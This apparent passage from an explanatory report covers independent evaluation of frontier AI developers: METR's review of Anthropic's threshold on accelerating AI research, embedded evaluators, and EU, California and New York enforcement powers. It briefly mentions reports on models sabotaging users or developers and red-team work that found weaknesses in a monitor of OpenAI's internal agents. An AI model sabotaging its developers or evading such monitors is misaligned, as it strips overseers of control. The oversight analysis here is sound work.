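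METR's criticism was therefore more about presentation than about a hidden danger. The published statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but concealed how close that estimate was. No amount of testing Claude through an interface could have revealed this.

### Did METR's review change Anthropic's position?

The threshold in Anthropic's policy is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two, provided AI plausibly causes a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to speed up further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's account changed in the documents for its share sale.

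| 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| October 26 | Anthropic's registration statement warns that the company may notice a significant acceleration only after it has occurred |
| October 29 | METR's work at Anthropic ends |
| November 2 | An amended filing says this has already happened in the past, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
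| November 9 | A document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2 says that this model probably does not meet the threshold |
| November 10 | A second amendment says that Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. Anthropic said on November 10 that it based its decision on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

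METR's publication can't explain the whole change, even though that announcement came only five days later, because Anthropic had already warned on November 2 that it might be about to meet the threshold. METR's work could still have had an effect before it became public. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, so it must have known the contents before November 5, and METR's staff had been discussing the same data with Anthropic's researchers for eleven weeks.

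Anthropic had other reasons to act. In its private report, it had judged the threshold close in August, and it had gathered more evidence since then. It was about to sell shares to the public, and companies that leave important facts out of a prospectus can be sued. It also based the decision on forecasts, whereas METR's published estimate mainly concerned past progress. METR saw some of those forecasts but could not publish them.

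The review may well have affected the timing or the wording, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic would have reached a different conclusion without it. McCandlish remarked that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which could be true whether or not the review changed Anthropic's conclusion. An October draft in which Anthropic planned to deny meeting the threshold would be much better evidence of METR's influence.

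It is also unclear whether the decision changed anything about the models. No training run or release is known to have changed because of the announcement, and on November 10 Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications." For a developer that reaches the threshold, the policy describes plans to record all critical development work, use AI to look for dangerous behavior by staff and models, pursue more ambitious security research, and test alignment systematically. The policy also gives stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

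### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has given METR more freedom over time. In 2025 it shared drafts, some of them unredacted, of a report on whether its models might sabotage their users or developer. Both that report and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) changed during the process. Anthropic could still have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which came out on October 20, 2026. The review states that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments changed none of the reviewers' conclusions. The reviewers had agreed to terms that allowed a veto before Anthropic announced better ones.

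The new arrangement followed a promise Dario Amodei made in September, when he called on AI companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started to receive such access. Six METR employees had company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can still require some redactions.

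An embedded evaluator can notice things that no one thought to report. If a team skips a test to meet a launch date, someone working nearby may hear about it the same week, while an outside reviewer may see only a final report that doesn't mention the test. Amodei also wanted the evaluators to examine how the company trains its models and to report incidents. This would let them discover problems while they are still easy to fix.

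Amodei compared the plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, while a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's authority. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that their social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

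Gyges wrote this in September, before METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report and its redactions. The criticism suggests that METR is more independent than Gyges feared. The point about authority still holds, because a bank supervisor can order a bank to change a risky practice, while METR can only recommend changes to Anthropic.

METR's work at OpenAI exposed another gap, in checking whether a developer has fixed the problems that testers find. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several in the version that ran until July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. The findings seem to have led to real changes, but outsiders can't tell whether the patches work unless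 someone repeats the test.

### Powers to compel

Three laws give public authorities rights over the developers of the largest models. Only the European Union's AI Act includes a general power to test a model and order changes to it.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
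| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Can the authority demand to test the model? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it order changes to the model? | Yes, in some circumstances | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

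The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office would usually begin by requesting documents. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer has complied, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." This could include the kind of access Casper and colleagues recommend.

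If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, so this power would rarely cover a model's tone or everyday refusals. A developer that refuses access or ignores an order can be fined. For a developer with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

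These enforcement powers began to apply on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. No publicly known order under these powers has changed or withdrawn a model, so for now the right is nominal. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok's sexualized images in January 2026, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

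The office may influence developers without giving orders. Most leading developers signed a code of practice in 2025 under which they send the office a report on each new high-risk model, covering the risks they found and the measures they took. A developer may add a safeguard because it expects questions about the report.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

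New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to California's law. The bill the legislature originally passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed version instead relies on published frameworks and incident reports. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

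SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can be punished for what it publishes even if the law can't change its model. The prohibition would cover an invented test result, but it would be harder to apply to a claim like "less than a factor of 2," which matched the company's central estimate.

### Whether publication is enough

METR's reviews give some support to the idea that developers have reason to work more carefully when they know evaluators will read their private data. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not provide enough evidence for its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no." METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public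 version in line with the review.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly for publishing the evidence behind such judgments. Companies rarely share details with competitors in private, so published reports are the main way they learn which safety methods work elsewhere. Publication lets independent scientists, who gain much less from fast development, help set standards. It also lets readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a developer to hire a friendly one.

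Cotra also thinks talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove and nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She would rather have evaluators investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and publishing what they find. Her argument is persuasive for questions such as how fast AI research is accelerating, but it applies less well to software flaws like those in ChatGPT agent, where a retest gives a fairly clear answer.

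All three benefits depend on what the developer allows evaluators to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for permitting the investigation but suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena could show Congress the redacted details without revealing them to competitors, if Congress kept them confidential. But a subpoena only produces information, so Congress would still have to pass a law, or persuade an agency to use its existing powers, before anyone had to change a model.

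Disclosure works best when the finding is embarrassing to the developer and easy to fix. Anthropic could correct a miscounted survey in an afternoon. If evaluators concluded that it should delay training its next model by six months, publication would push the company to wait, but competitors that didn't delay would push it to go ahead.

An auditor without the power to compel disclosure may also be unable to finish the audit. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders might want such a check because OpenAI broke its promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could tell the public about this, but it had no right to the data.
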